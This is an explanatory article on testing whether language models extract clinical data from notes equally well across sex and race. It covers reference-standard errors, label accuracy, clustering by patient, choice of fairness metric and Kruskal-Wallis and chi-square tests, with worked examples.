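# Testing whether language models extract clinical data equally well across sex and race

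## What clinical extraction is and why its errors could differ between groups

Clinical extraction turns statements in free-text clinical notes into structured fields, such as a diagnosis, a date or a severity score. Doctors and nurses record much of what they know about a patient in prose, which is hard to count or compare in a database. Hospitals, disease registries and research groups have long employed trained staff to read charts and fill in forms. Some now give part of that work to large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large collections of text to process and produce text. In a subgroup audit, developers or researchers compare a model's extraction performance between groups of patients, here defined by sex or race. If a model overlooks more diagnoses in one group's notes, any study that relies on the output will make that group look healthier than it is.

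### From a note to a score

Here is an invented note:

> 64-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and hypertension, three days of worsening breathlessness. No chest pain. Father had a heart attack at 58. Takes metformin and lisinopril; stopped atorvastatin in March because of muscle aches. Legs swollen to mid-shin. Impression: new heart failure.

Suppose a hospital wants to extract a patient's own diagnoses and current medicines from a clinical note. A nurse reads the note and lists five items, while a model lists six.

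| Item | Nurse | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | yes | yes | correct |
| Hypertension | yes | yes | correct |
| Heart failure | yes | no | missed |
| Heart attack (the father's) | no | yes | wrong |
| Metformin | yes | yes | correct |
| Lisinopril | yes | yes | correct |
| Atorvastatin (stopped) | no | yes | wrong |

The nurse's list is the reference standard: the human-made answers against which auditors score the model's output. Recall is the share of items truly in the notes that the model extracts, here 4 of 5, or 0.80. Precision is the share of the model's extracted items that are correct, here 4 of 6, or 0.67. Medical papers often call these sensitivity and positive predictive value. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

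F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it stays close to the lower of the two, and a model cannot get a high F1 just by listing everything. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) had several openly available models repeat a chart review of 10,659 adults admitted to a Calgary hospital. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, came close to listing everything, with a mean recall of 0.97 and a mean precision of 0.4. A larger model, phi 4, was more balanced, with a mean recall of 0.81 and a mean precision of 0.77.

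Reference standards contain mistakes too. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's output with entries that staff had made in a prostate cancer research database. When an expert rechecked the entries for ten test patients, about 7.5% needed correction. Among the other 90 patients, the researchers looked at 24 date fields that staff had left blank and the model had filled in. The notes contained the information in 23 of the 24 cases, although the model gave the right date in only 14. In an audit, if staff had entered data less carefully for one group, the model would seem to make more errors in that group even if it did not.

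### How accurate the models now are

Recent models extract data well from some very long records. Dickerson, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records*, studied 100 Stanford breast cancer patients, mostly with complicated histories. The median chart was about 3,100 pages long. Their software split each chart into paragraph-length pieces, searched for the pieces relevant to each question and passed them to an LLM with instructions to answer in a fixed format. Four breast oncologists divided the same charts among themselves to create the reference standard. The best model agreed with the oncologist for 99% of patients on whether the cancer had recurred, 99% on hormone receptor status and 91% on clinical stage.

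Treatment history was harder to extract. A second oncologist also reviewed every chart so the researchers could see how much two experts differ. They measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. For the exact sequence of drug treatments, the two oncologists reached 0.86, the best model 0.77, and research coordinators, who often do this job, 0.53.

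*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) converted 300,720 discharge summaries from MIMIC, a public database of hospital records, into tables for under €2,000. Three doctors checked samples of the model-extracted items and found 92.2% to 99.8% of them correct, depending on the section of the summary. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on heart registry questions about 25 patients. The model's answer exactly matched the human consensus 87% of the time, while two human abstractors agreed with each other about 98% of the time. Accuracy was 96% on questions about medicines and simple events and 62% on the timing of events, though the second figure covers only four timing questions. A company that sells chart abstraction ran the study, and two of the four authors work there.

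Averages like these can hide a gap, meaning a difference in a performance score between two groups. The main article by Dickerson and colleagues does not break its results down by race. Doing so would have revealed little, because 99% agreement in 100 patients means only about one disagreement across all the groups.

### Telling a gap from chance

Suppose an audit checks whether a model extracts one diagnosis per patient. The model extracts it for 368 of 400 White patients (92%) and 86 of 100 Black patients (86%), a gap in recall of 6 percentage points. The model may really do worse for Black patients, or their sample may by chance have included a few more difficult notes.

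The null hypothesis is that recall would be equal if the auditors could test unlimited numbers of patients from each group. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions were true. In this example, the recall of both groups together is 454/500, or 0.908. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample, is √(0.908 × 0.092 × (1/400 + 1/100)) = 0.032. The observed gap is 1.86 times the standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.06.

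Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or lower, so this one narrowly misses. A p-value of 0.06 does not mean there is a 6% chance that the model is fair, or that luck produced the gap. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against both readings in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, which sets out the American Statistical Association's position, and add that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of a difference.

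A confidence interval indicates how large the gap might be. The 95% interval here runs from about −1 to 13 percentage points, where a negative number would mean better recall for Black patients. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe such an interval as the range of values more compatible with the data than those outside it, provided the statistical model is right. These data are therefore compatible with both no gap and a gap of 13 points. The 95% describes how often the method works. If auditors repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true gap.

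### Differences already in the notes

A model could make more errors for one group because clinicians write about that group differently. In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million notes from one American health system for wording that casts doubt on a patient, such as "claims", "insists" or "poor historian". After adjustment for age, insurance, diagnoses and other factors, the odds of such wording were 29% higher in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients, and 15% lower in notes about Asian patients. A model recording whether a patient takes her medicine might well treat "she insists she takes it" differently from "she takes it".

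That last step is an inference, since Beach and colleagues counted phrases and did not test extraction. The phrases also appeared in under 1% of notes. Even if every one of them caused an error, the share of notes with such an error would differ by about 0.4 percentage points between Black and White patients. Beach and colleagues think the phrases are part of a larger pattern, because clinicians can also convey doubt in subtler ways. The differences also do not all go in the same direction. In *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, Black patients had higher odds of both stigmatizing language and language that respected their autonomy.

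In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) asked more broadly how much notes reveal about race once the obvious words are removed. They used nursing notes on nearly 58,000 patients who described themselves as Black or White, from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Columbia University's medical center in New York. They deleted explicit racial terms, and at Columbia also neighborhoods and other proxies, then trained models to predict race from the remaining text. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the best model reached 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

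Some of the predictive words reflected illness. Mentions of sickle cell disease, asthma and hypertension, which are more common among Black patients, predicted that a patient was Black. Other words are harder to explain. In Boston, "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" predicted that a patient was White, though nurses ought to record those signs in everyone. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73.

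An audit that uses notes as its source of truth cannot detect findings that are missing from the notes. Adam and colleagues suggest that nurses may overlook bruising on darker skin. If so, the bruise will not be in the chart, the human abstractor and the model will both leave the field empty, and the audit will count the model as correct.

Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the Boston notes to 42 physicians, who chose the right race 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. When they said they had "some idea" of the patient's race, they were right only 40% of the time. The researchers warn that a human overseeing a model therefore could not tell that it was relying on race. The warning seems fair, but the test does not show that models beat physicians on the same notes. The researchers deliberately picked four notes that a model had classified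 correctly, four that it had got wrong and two on which it was unsure, so the model would also have scored about half on that set.

They simulated the possible effects on patients using real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and made-up treatment decisions. They assigned a condition at random to half the patients, then "treated" eligible Black patients less often than eligible White ones. A model trained on these decisions recommended treatment less often for Black patients, even though racial terms had been deleted from the notes. A 10-point bias in the training decisions led to a 3-point gap in the recommendations, and a 30-point bias led to a gap of nearly 10 points.

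This is good evidence that deleting racial terms does not stop a model from detecting race, but it is weaker evidence about extraction. The simulated model learned from biased decisions and had to predict a choice, whereas an extraction model usually has the answer somewhere in its input. Race seems most likely to matter where the text is ambiguous and the model has to rely on what is typical. The models were also much simpler than today's, though newer ones can detect race from text too. In *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (2024), GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 identified patients' race from conversations more often than chance, while Claude-3 declined to answer.

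### Harder cases, training data and stated demographics

A gap in accuracy can also arise when a model answers each kind of question equally well for every group. If a disease more often takes an unusual course in one group, that group's charts will contain more of the material that models extract less accurately. Matheson and colleagues measured 96% accuracy on simple questions and 62% on questions about timing. If timing questions made up 10% of the questions for men and 30% for women, and the rest were simple, overall accuracy would be 92.6% for men and 85.8% for women, a gap of almost 7 points. These proportions are invented, and Matheson and colleagues did not compare groups.

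Uneven training data could also cause errors to differ between groups. ClinicalBERT, an older language model that many medical researchers have used, learned its clinical vocabulary from a single Boston hospital's records from 2001 to 2012 (*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, 2026). In the cohort that Adam and colleagues drew from the same records, about 10% of patients were Black. A model with fewer examples of how clinicians describe a group may do worse on that group's notes. It is unclear how far this applies to general-purpose LLMs, which learn mostly from text outside hospitals.

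Finally, the stated sex or race may itself affect a model's output. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) had models summarize 617 pairs of care records that differed only in the person's gender, which is called a demographic swap test. Summaries by Google's Gemma downplayed women's health needs relative to men's, while those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference. A model has more freedom over what to emphasize when summarizing than when filling in a field, so the Gemma result may not apply to extraction.

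### What the wider evidence amounts to

In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and reported that 22 of them (92%) found bias. Of the 11 studies that examined race or ethnicity, 10 found bias.

The review's table does not support those totals. It lists four studies with no significant bias or only minimal bias, which leaves at most 20. The review also describes three of the 11 studies of race or ethnicity as finding no significant racial difference (one on healthcare-related text, one on diagnostic accuracy and one on medical advice), which leaves at most eight. Omar and colleagues caution that studies with negative results are less likely to be published, which would raise the share of published studies that report bias.

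The review's tasks vary even more than its results, and include diagnosis, recommendation letters, pictures of surgeons and simplified radiology reports. The problem persists in text generated by newer models. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, examined 36,000 invented patient descriptions from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 and found frequent racial and gender stereotypes about who gets which disease. But a model that stereotypes invented patients may still copy a real patient's diagnosis correctly.

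According to the review's table, only one of the 24 studies concerns extraction from clinical notes, a 2024 paper by Xie and colleagues on seizures. They found little bias within the model, but the extracted data showed worse seizure outcomes for patients with public insurance and for those from poorer areas. Those patients may really have had more seizures, or the model may have misread their notes more often. Separating the two explanations requires measuring the model's error rate in each group against a reference standard.

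## Choosing the groups, the unit of analysis and the score

Before auditors can compare a model's error rates, they have to decide who belongs to each group, what counts as one observation and which score to use. Any of these choices can create or hide a gap between groups, even if the model stays the same.

### Where the labels come from

Most audits take sex and race from the hospital record, where a registration clerk usually enters them at the first visit. Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, compared the record with families' own answers for 561 patients at a children's hospital in Kansas City. The two matched for about three-quarters of the children. Among children whose families described them only as Black, the record matched for 98%. The record showed a combination for only 55% of children whose families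 named Black together with another identity, and for only 33% of those whose families named White together with another identity.

Some of this mismatch comes from differences in the questions. The researchers always asked whether the family used any other words for the child's background, while the hospital's closest equivalent question was optional. The hospital had also found that clerks sometimes guess a patient's race to avoid asking an awkward question.

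Records for adults contain errors too. In *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, recorded race differed from the patient's own answer for 13% of 117 patients. In *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*, Klinger and colleagues found that 70.9% of the patients who called themselves Black were recorded as Black, as were 1.2% of the other patients.

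Wrong labels mix the groups, which usually makes a gap look smaller. When auditors compare two groups, and the model does equally well for correctly and wrongly labeled members of the same group:

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of patients labeled as the first group who really belong to it, and b is the same share for the second group. If 17.5% of a hospital's patients are Black, Klinger's figures give a = 0.93 for patients labeled Black and b = 0.94 for everyone else. A true gap of 10 percentage points would then appear as about 8.7 points. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* found that error rates varied widely between Florida hospitals, so the loss may be larger or smaller elsewhere, and auditors cannot assume that a statewide figure applies to their own hospital.

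Race and ethnicity categories are changing. Hospital fields often follow a 1997 federal standard that had separate questions for Hispanic ethnicity and race. The US Office of Management and Budget replaced it with a standard that describes the categories as "sociopolitical constructs" (OMB, 2024). The new standard uses one combined question, allows several answers and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category. OMB (2025) gave existing federal data collections until September 2029 to comply. Some collections are dropping race questions altogether, according to *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). An audit that covers several years or hospitals may therefore combine answers to different questions.

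"White" can mean different things in different audits. *Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes* compares race and ethnicity separately, so its White group can include Hispanic patients. *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, a Minnesota study of COVID symptoms, lists White, Black, Asian and Hispanic as categories of a single variable.

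Sex is easier to obtain, but the field may record either sex assigned at birth or gender. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) studied notes about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-expansive patients, and decided not to use the gender field because it often shows these patients' sex assigned at birth. An audit by sex should state which one its field records and how many patients have neither "male" nor "female" in it.

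### Guessing ethnicity from names

Some organizations hold no race data. Gondara, Simkin and colleagues (2024), in *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models*, tested a pair of language models that British Columbia's cancer registry uses to decide whether a pathology report describes a tumor it must record. They could look up each patient's sex but not ethnicity, so they guessed ethnicity from names with the open-source program ethnicolr. The program produced a guess for 11,576 of the 30,400 test reports, and they kept only those. Because many of the groups were small, they merged everyone not labeled White into one group, which gave 89% White and 11% non-White.

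| Group | Recall (tumors to record) | Specificity (other reports) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Non-White | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Female | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Male | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Specificity here is the share of reports the registry does not need that the model classifies correctly. Gondara and colleagues conclude that the models do about equally well for all four groups, but they give no tests or confidence intervals. They also acknowledge many caveats to guessing from names and call it a starting point.

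The comparison by ethnicity is much weaker than the one by sex. Sood and Laohaprapanon built ethnicolr partly from Florida's voter register (*Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name*, 2018). When they tested its full-name model on other Florida voters, it correctly identified 95% of White voters, 73% of Hispanic voters, 49% of Asian voters and 43% of Black voters. They had left out multiracial and Native American voters because there were too few. Only about 2% of the remaining voters were Asian, whereas British Columbia has large Chinese and South Asian communities.

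In the Florida test, 86% of the people whom the program labeled White were White, and the published figures imply that about 80% of those with any other label were non-White. At those rates, the formula for wrong labels shows that a true gap of 10 points between White and non-White patients would shrink to 10 × (0.86 + 0.80 − 1), or 6.6 points. The rates for British Columbia are unknown and could be worse. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) similarly finds that, for guessed labels in general, the error in a measured gap grows with both the true gap and the labels' error rate.

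Guessed labels can also exaggerate a gap. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared self-reported race with guesses from names and addresses, using car insurance prices in North Carolina. The guesses were wrong more often in some kinds of neighborhood than others, and those errors were related to price even after adjustment. As a result, some estimated differences were too small and others too large. The same could happen in a clinical audit if the program guessed race most accurately for patients of a clinic whose notes were unusually hard to read.

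The registry study also lost 62% of its test reports because the program made no guess for them. If the models did worse on those reports, the table would not show it.

### Missing labels, merged groups and combinations

Merging groups can hide a gap even when every label is right. The recall of 0.98 for non-White patients in British Columbia could be an average of 0.99 for four-fifths of the cases and 0.94 for the remaining fifth. The model would then miss tumors six times as often in the smaller group.

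"Other" groups are harder still to interpret. In the Minnesota COVID study, "Others" made up 11.5% of the test set and included patients who had declined to give a race. In the chemotherapy study, the model had an F1 of 0.79 for patients of "Other" race and 1.00 for those of "Other" ethnicity. If either score had been low, the developers would hardly have known where to look for the cause, because patients recorded as "Other" may have nothing else in common. Auditors should at least count "declined", "unknown" and "another race" separately.

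Auditors must also decide how to handle patients with no recorded race. They can drop these patients or estimate the missing values, but according to *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System*, both approaches may introduce bias. For example, a patient who arrives unconscious can't report their race and may also have long, complicated notes. If most such patients come from one group, dropping them makes the model look better for that group than it is. As a simple precaution, auditors can also score the model on patients with no recorded race and see whether it does unusually badly on them.

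Comparing sexes and races separately can miss a problem that affects only some combinations. Suppose an audit has equal numbers of patients in four groups, with these invented values for recall:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Black | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The model shows no gap between the races or between the sexes, but it misses more than twice as many cases in White women and Black men as in White men and Black women.

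Combining characteristics quickly leaves few patients in each group, however. Xue and colleagues had 366 notes about gender-expansive patients, of which only 22 concerned Hispanic patients and three concerned Asian patients. They treated their analyses of combinations as exploratory and, for their main regressions, merged the rarest races into "other". Small groups make real gaps hard to detect, but auditors can still publish the number of patients and errors in each group so that others can pool the figures later. They should also fix the list of groups before seeing any scores, so that they can't try several ways of merging groups and report whichever shows the smallest gap.

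### One patient, many notes

The unit of analysis is what a test counts as one observation, which can be a patient, a note or an extracted field. Standard formulas assume that observations are independent, so that one result gives no information about another. Notes about the same patient break this assumption because clinicians copy text from one note to the next, and a patient's unusual history appears in every note. A model that misreads the history once will probably misread it again.

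In *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2026) trained models to find falls, delirium, frailty and nine other problems of old age. They used 2,040 summaries from 200 patients in Scotland, about ten per patient. The data controllers, who decide how others may use the records, did not let the researchers link summaries to patients because they feared someone could be identified.

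Because of the ban, the researchers could not audit the models by sex, ethnicity or any other characteristic. They also could not keep all of a patient's summaries on the same side of the split between training and test data, so a model may have been tested on near-copies of summaries it was trained on. Guellil and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe the audit they would run if they had permission. They would compare precision, recall and F1 between groups, along with note length and how often each syndrome appears, then check whether any gap in scores remained after accounting for those differences in the notes.

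Their confidence intervals are probably also too narrow. For one model they report a recall of 0.898 with a 95% interval from 0.886 to 0.910, using a formula that treats every mention of a syndrome as independent, although mentions in the same patient's summaries are not. They give no intervals for whole documents because those results are built up from individual mentions and so are not independent.

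Statisticians estimate the effect of such clustering with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of notes per patient. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results for one patient are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different patients) to 1 (identical). With ten notes per patient and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 2,000 notes carry about as much information as 540 independent ones (2,000 / 3.7). At a recall of 0.90, the margin of error is 2.5 percentage points instead of the 1.3 that the standard formula gives, so an auditor who relies on that formula will too often mistake chance variation for a real gap between groups.

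The unit of analysis also determines which patients' errors count most. Suppose nine patients have one note each and a tenth has 11. If the model reads the nine patients' notes correctly and all of the tenth's incorrectly, recall is 9 of 20 notes, or 45%, but the model is right about 9 of 10 patients. The note-level figure matters more to a hospital that displays extracted data beside each note, while the patient-level figure matters more to a researcher who needs one diagnosis per patient.

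The simplest remedy is to use one result per patient. Auditors who need to analyze notes separately can use statistical tests that account for clustering by patient. In either case, they should report the number of both patients and notes in each group, as *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* does.

### Which score to compare

Suppose a model has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for a condition in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. The condition affects 30% of the first group and 10% of the second.

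| | Group 1 (30%) | Group 2 (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 300 | 100 |
| Correctly extracted | 270 | 90 |
| Patients without it | 700 | 900 |
| Wrongly extracted | 35 | 45 |
| Precision | 270/305 = 0.885 | 90/135 = 0.667 |
| F1 | 0.893 | 0.766 |

The model is equally good in both groups at recognizing the condition and at recognizing its absence. Precision still differs by 22 points because the second group has more healthy patients and fewer sick ones, which leads to more false alarms and fewer correct extractions. F1 also differs because it includes precision.

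Prevalence often varies this much in practice. Xue and colleagues found stigmatizing language in 62% of notes about gender-expansive patients and 26% of the comparison notes. A detector with the example's recall and specificity would have a precision of 0.97 on the first set and 0.86 on the second.

F1 can also depend on how much there is to extract. In the chemotherapy study, the researchers calculated F1 for each record, and the average was 0.54 for records with one diagnosis category and 0.79 for those with more than two. The same model could therefore have a higher F1 for a group with more complicated illnesses.

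Precision is still useful, because a researcher who builds a list of patients from the second group needs to know that a third of them do not have the condition. But a gap in precision alone does not show that the model reads one group's notes less well.

Equal opportunity is a fairness standard that requires equal recall in each group. Equalized odds also requires an equal false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity. The model in the table meets both standards. When prevalence differs between groups, a model that meets equalized odds must have unequal precision unless it makes no false positives, so auditors cannot demand equal recall, false positive rate and precision together. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* uses recall, false positive rate and F1 together to assess fairness, and a model could fail that test purely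 because prevalence differs between groups.

Demographic parity requires a model to give positive answers equally often in every group, regardless of the true answers. *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* reports this measure, along with equal opportunity, for predictions such as death within a year. Demographic parity is poorly suited to extraction because the true rates can differ between groups. Sickle cell disease, for example, is more common among Black patients, so a model that extracted every diagnosis correctly would violate demographic parity.

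The choice between the other standards depends on the use. Xue and colleagues adopted equalized odds but prioritized the false positive rate, because their tool flags notes for review and unequal false alarms would expose one group's notes to more scrutiny. For a disease registry, missed cases may matter more. Specificity also requires a countable set of negatives, which exists when a model answers yes or no about a fixed list of conditions. When the model instead lists every diagnosis it finds, there is no definite number of diagnoses it correctly left out, so auditors usually have to rely on recall and precision.

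Some audits use the 80% rule, which US regulators introduced in 1978 to screen for discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. The rule is very lenient when applied to recall. A model with a recall of 0.90 in one group and 0.72 in another passes, since 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80, although it misses 10% of cases in the first group and 28% in the second. With recalls of 0.98 and 0.90, the ratio is 0.92, but the miss rate is five times as high in the second group. The rule also doesn't adjust for sample size. The difference in recall in percentage points, with a confidence interval, is more informative.

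### When the reference standard is wrong

Annotators who make different mistakes for different groups can hide a real gap as well as create a false one.

Suppose the notes of 100 patients in each group document a condition, and the model finds 90 in each. In the second group, the annotators also mark ten patients who do not have the condition, perhaps because they mistake a relative's illness for the patient's. The model correctly leaves those ten out, but the audit counts them as misses. Measured recall is 0.90 in the first group and 90/110, or 0.82, in the second, an 8-point gap caused entirely by the annotators' errors.

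Now suppose the model really is worse for the second group and finds only 80 of the 100 cases. The 20 notes it misses are vague, and the annotators overlook the condition in 11 of them. The reference standard then contains 89 cases, of which the model finds 80, so measured recall is 0.90 in both groups and the 10-point gap disappears. Annotators are more likely to share the model's mistakes when they correct its draft instead of reading the notes from scratch.

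If the annotators overlook cases at random, recall stays about the same but precision falls, because the model will find most of the overlooked cases and each one it finds will count as a false positive.

The usual safeguard is to have two people annotate the same notes independently. Guellil and colleagues did this for their whole test set and settled every disagreement, but they had no group labels, so they could not check whether agreement was lower for some groups. Xue and colleagues double-annotated about a tenth of their notes and report 92.5% agreement overall. That average could come from 97% agreement on one group's notes and 88% on the other's, so auditors should report agreement for each group. They should also recheck a sample of cases where the model and the annotators agree, because rechecking only the disagreements would miss any mistake that both made.

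### An example audit

A hospital wants to know whether its model finds one condition equally often in patients of different races. Two annotators read the charts independently and identify 400 patients whose notes document the condition. Each patient reported their own race and belongs to one group. The model reads all of a patient's notes and gives one yes-or-no answer, so the patient is the unit of analysis. The score is recall, so this is a test of equal opportunity.

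| Group | Patients | Effect of one more miss on recall |
|---|---|---|
| White | 280 | 0.4 points |
| Black | 70 | 1.4 points |
| Latino | 30 | 3.3 points |
| Asian | 20 | 5.0 points |

If the condition appears in one chart in five, the annotators have to read about 2,000 charts to find 400 such patients. The hospital also needs a sample of patients without the condition, because a model that answered yes for every patient would have perfect recall in all four groups.

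## Testing for differences with Kruskal-Wallis and its alternatives

Once auditors have a group label and a result for each patient, they need to test whether the groups differ by more than chance would explain. They often use the Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares the ranks of the scores instead of the scores themselves. The right test depends on what the auditors have recorded, so Kruskal-Wallis suits only some audits.

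| What the auditors have | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| One score per patient, three or more groups | Kruskal-Wallis, then Dunn's test |
| One score per patient, two groups | Mann-Whitney |
| One yes-or-no result per patient | Pearson's chi-square, or Fisher's exact test if counts are small |
| One score per variable in each group | Friedman, with reservations |
| A single score for each whole group | Permutation test or patient-level bootstrap |
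| Several notes or fields per patient | Patient-level bootstrap or mixed model |

### Why auditors rank the scores

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) is the usual way to compare several averages. It compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. Calculating its p-values requires assuming that the scores in each group roughly follow a bell curve, and this assumption matters most when groups are small. Extraction scores rarely have that shape because a model often gets everything right in an easy note, so many patients have an F1 of exactly 1.0 and a minority score much lower.

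Kruskal and Wallis (1952), in *Use of Ranks in One-Criterion Variance Analysis*, proposed replacing each observation with its rank among all the observations, from lowest to highest. Their test does not assume the data follow a bell curve. Like ANOVA, it allows groups of different sizes. When the data do follow a bell curve and the samples are large, the two-group version needs only about 5% more observations than the standard t-test to have the same power, meaning the same chance of detecting a real difference.

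The null hypothesis of the Kruskal-Wallis test is that the scores in every group come from the same distribution, as *A Nonparametric test for the Several Sample Problem* (Kruskal, 1952) sets out formally. A small p-value is evidence against that hypothesis, but it does not show that the means differ or which group's mean is higher. Suppose a model has an F1 of 1.0 for 80% of White patients and 0 for the other 20%, while every Black patient has an F1 of 0.9. In 80% of random pairs of one White and one Black patient, the White patient has the higher score, so White patients have the higher average rank. But their mean F1 is 0.80, compared with 0.90 for Black patients. Auditors should therefore report each group's mean next to the p-value.

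A difference in spread can also produce a significant result. Kruskal and Wallis imagined two groups of eight with equal population means, where one group varies so much that all its scores fall outside the range of the other's. The test would then give a result significant at the 1% level about 7% of the time.

### The calculation by hand

Suppose an audit covers ten patients, with one F1 score each. The numbers in brackets are ranks, from 1 for the lowest score to 10 for the highest.

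| Group | F1 (rank) | Rank sum | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.95 (10), 0.90 (8), 0.88 (7), 0.84 (5) | 30 | 0.89 |
| Black | 0.92 (9), 0.80 (4), 0.78 (3) | 16 | 0.83 |
| Asian | 0.86 (6), 0.75 (2), 0.70 (1) | 9 | 0.77 |

The test statistic is:

H = 12/(N(N+1)) × sum(R_i²/n_i) − 3(N+1)

Here N is the total number of patients, n_i is the number in group i and R_i is that group's rank sum. Filling in the numbers gives:

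H = 12/(10 × 11) × (30²/4 + 16²/3 + 9²/3) − 3 × 11 = 36.80 − 33 = 3.80

H is 0 when all three groups have the same average rank, and it grows as the average ranks move apart. Here the average ranks are 7.5, 5.3 and 3.0.

To get a p-value, software usually compares H with the chi-square distribution, which describes how H varies by chance when the groups are reasonably large. Its setting, called degrees of freedom, is the number of groups minus one. With three groups, the p-value is e^(−H/2), here e^(−1.90), or 0.15. The result is not significant, although the White and Asian means differ by 12 percentage points.

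Ranking also discards the size of each difference. If the lowest Asian score were 0.20 instead of 0.70, it would still have rank 1 and H would still be 3.80, but the gap between the White and Asian means would be 29 points. An audit that uses only this test could miss a model that fails badly for a few patients.

### Ties and very small groups

Patients with equal scores share the average of the ranks they occupy. Two patients tied for fourth and fifth place, for example, both get 4.5. Ties make the ranks vary less, which leaves H too low unless the auditor divides it by a correction:

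1 − sum(t³ − t)/(N³ − N)

Here t is the number of patients in each set of tied scores. Kruskal and Wallis considered the correction minor as long as no more than a quarter of the observations are tied, but extraction scores can easily exceed that. Suppose 60 of 100 patients have an F1 of 1.0 and the other 40 all have different scores. The correction is then 0.784. With three groups, an uncorrected H of 5.0 has a p-value of 0.08. Dividing by the correction raises H to 6.38 and lowers the p-value to 0.04. The source code of R, a widely used free statistics program, shows that its function for the test makes this correction automatically, but an auditor working in a spreadsheet has to remember to apply it.

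The same function always takes its p-value from the chi-square distribution, however small the groups. For the ten patients, an exact p-value can be found by counting. Ten ranks can be divided among groups of four, three and three in 4,200 ways, and 694 of these give an H of at least 3.80. The exact p-value is 694/4,200, or 0.165, compared with the approximate 0.150 from the chi-square distribution.

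That difference would not change anyone's conclusion, but others might. In an example Kruskal and Wallis worked through, with groups of five, four and three, the exact p-value is 0.049 and the approximate one is 0.059, so only the exact one is below the usual 0.05 threshold. They tentatively judged the approximation safe when every group has at least five members.

The chi-square approximation can fail completely in smaller groups. If an audit has two patients in each of four groups, H is highest when both patients in one group score lowest, both in another score next lowest, and so on. *Expanded Kruskal-Wallis Tables* (Meyer and Seaman, 2012) gives an exact p-value just under 0.01 for this case, but the approximation gives 0.08. An auditor who used the approximation with these group sizes could therefore never find a significant difference at the 0.05 level. With groups of three, one, one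 and one, even the exact test cannot reach a p-value of 0.10.

### Yes-or-no results

Suppose the model in the example audit of 400 patients misses the condition in 39 of them:

| Group | Patients | Missed | Recall | Misses expected if recall were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 280 | 22 | 0.92 | 27.3 |
| Black | 70 | 9 | 0.87 | 6.8 |
| Latino | 30 | 4 | 0.87 | 2.9 |
| Asian | 20 | 4 | 0.80 | 2.0 |

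Pearson's chi-square test is the standard choice here. For each group, the auditor squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers of misses and divides it by the expected number. The auditor does the same for the patients the model found, then adds up all eight results. The total is 4.73, which with three degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.19.

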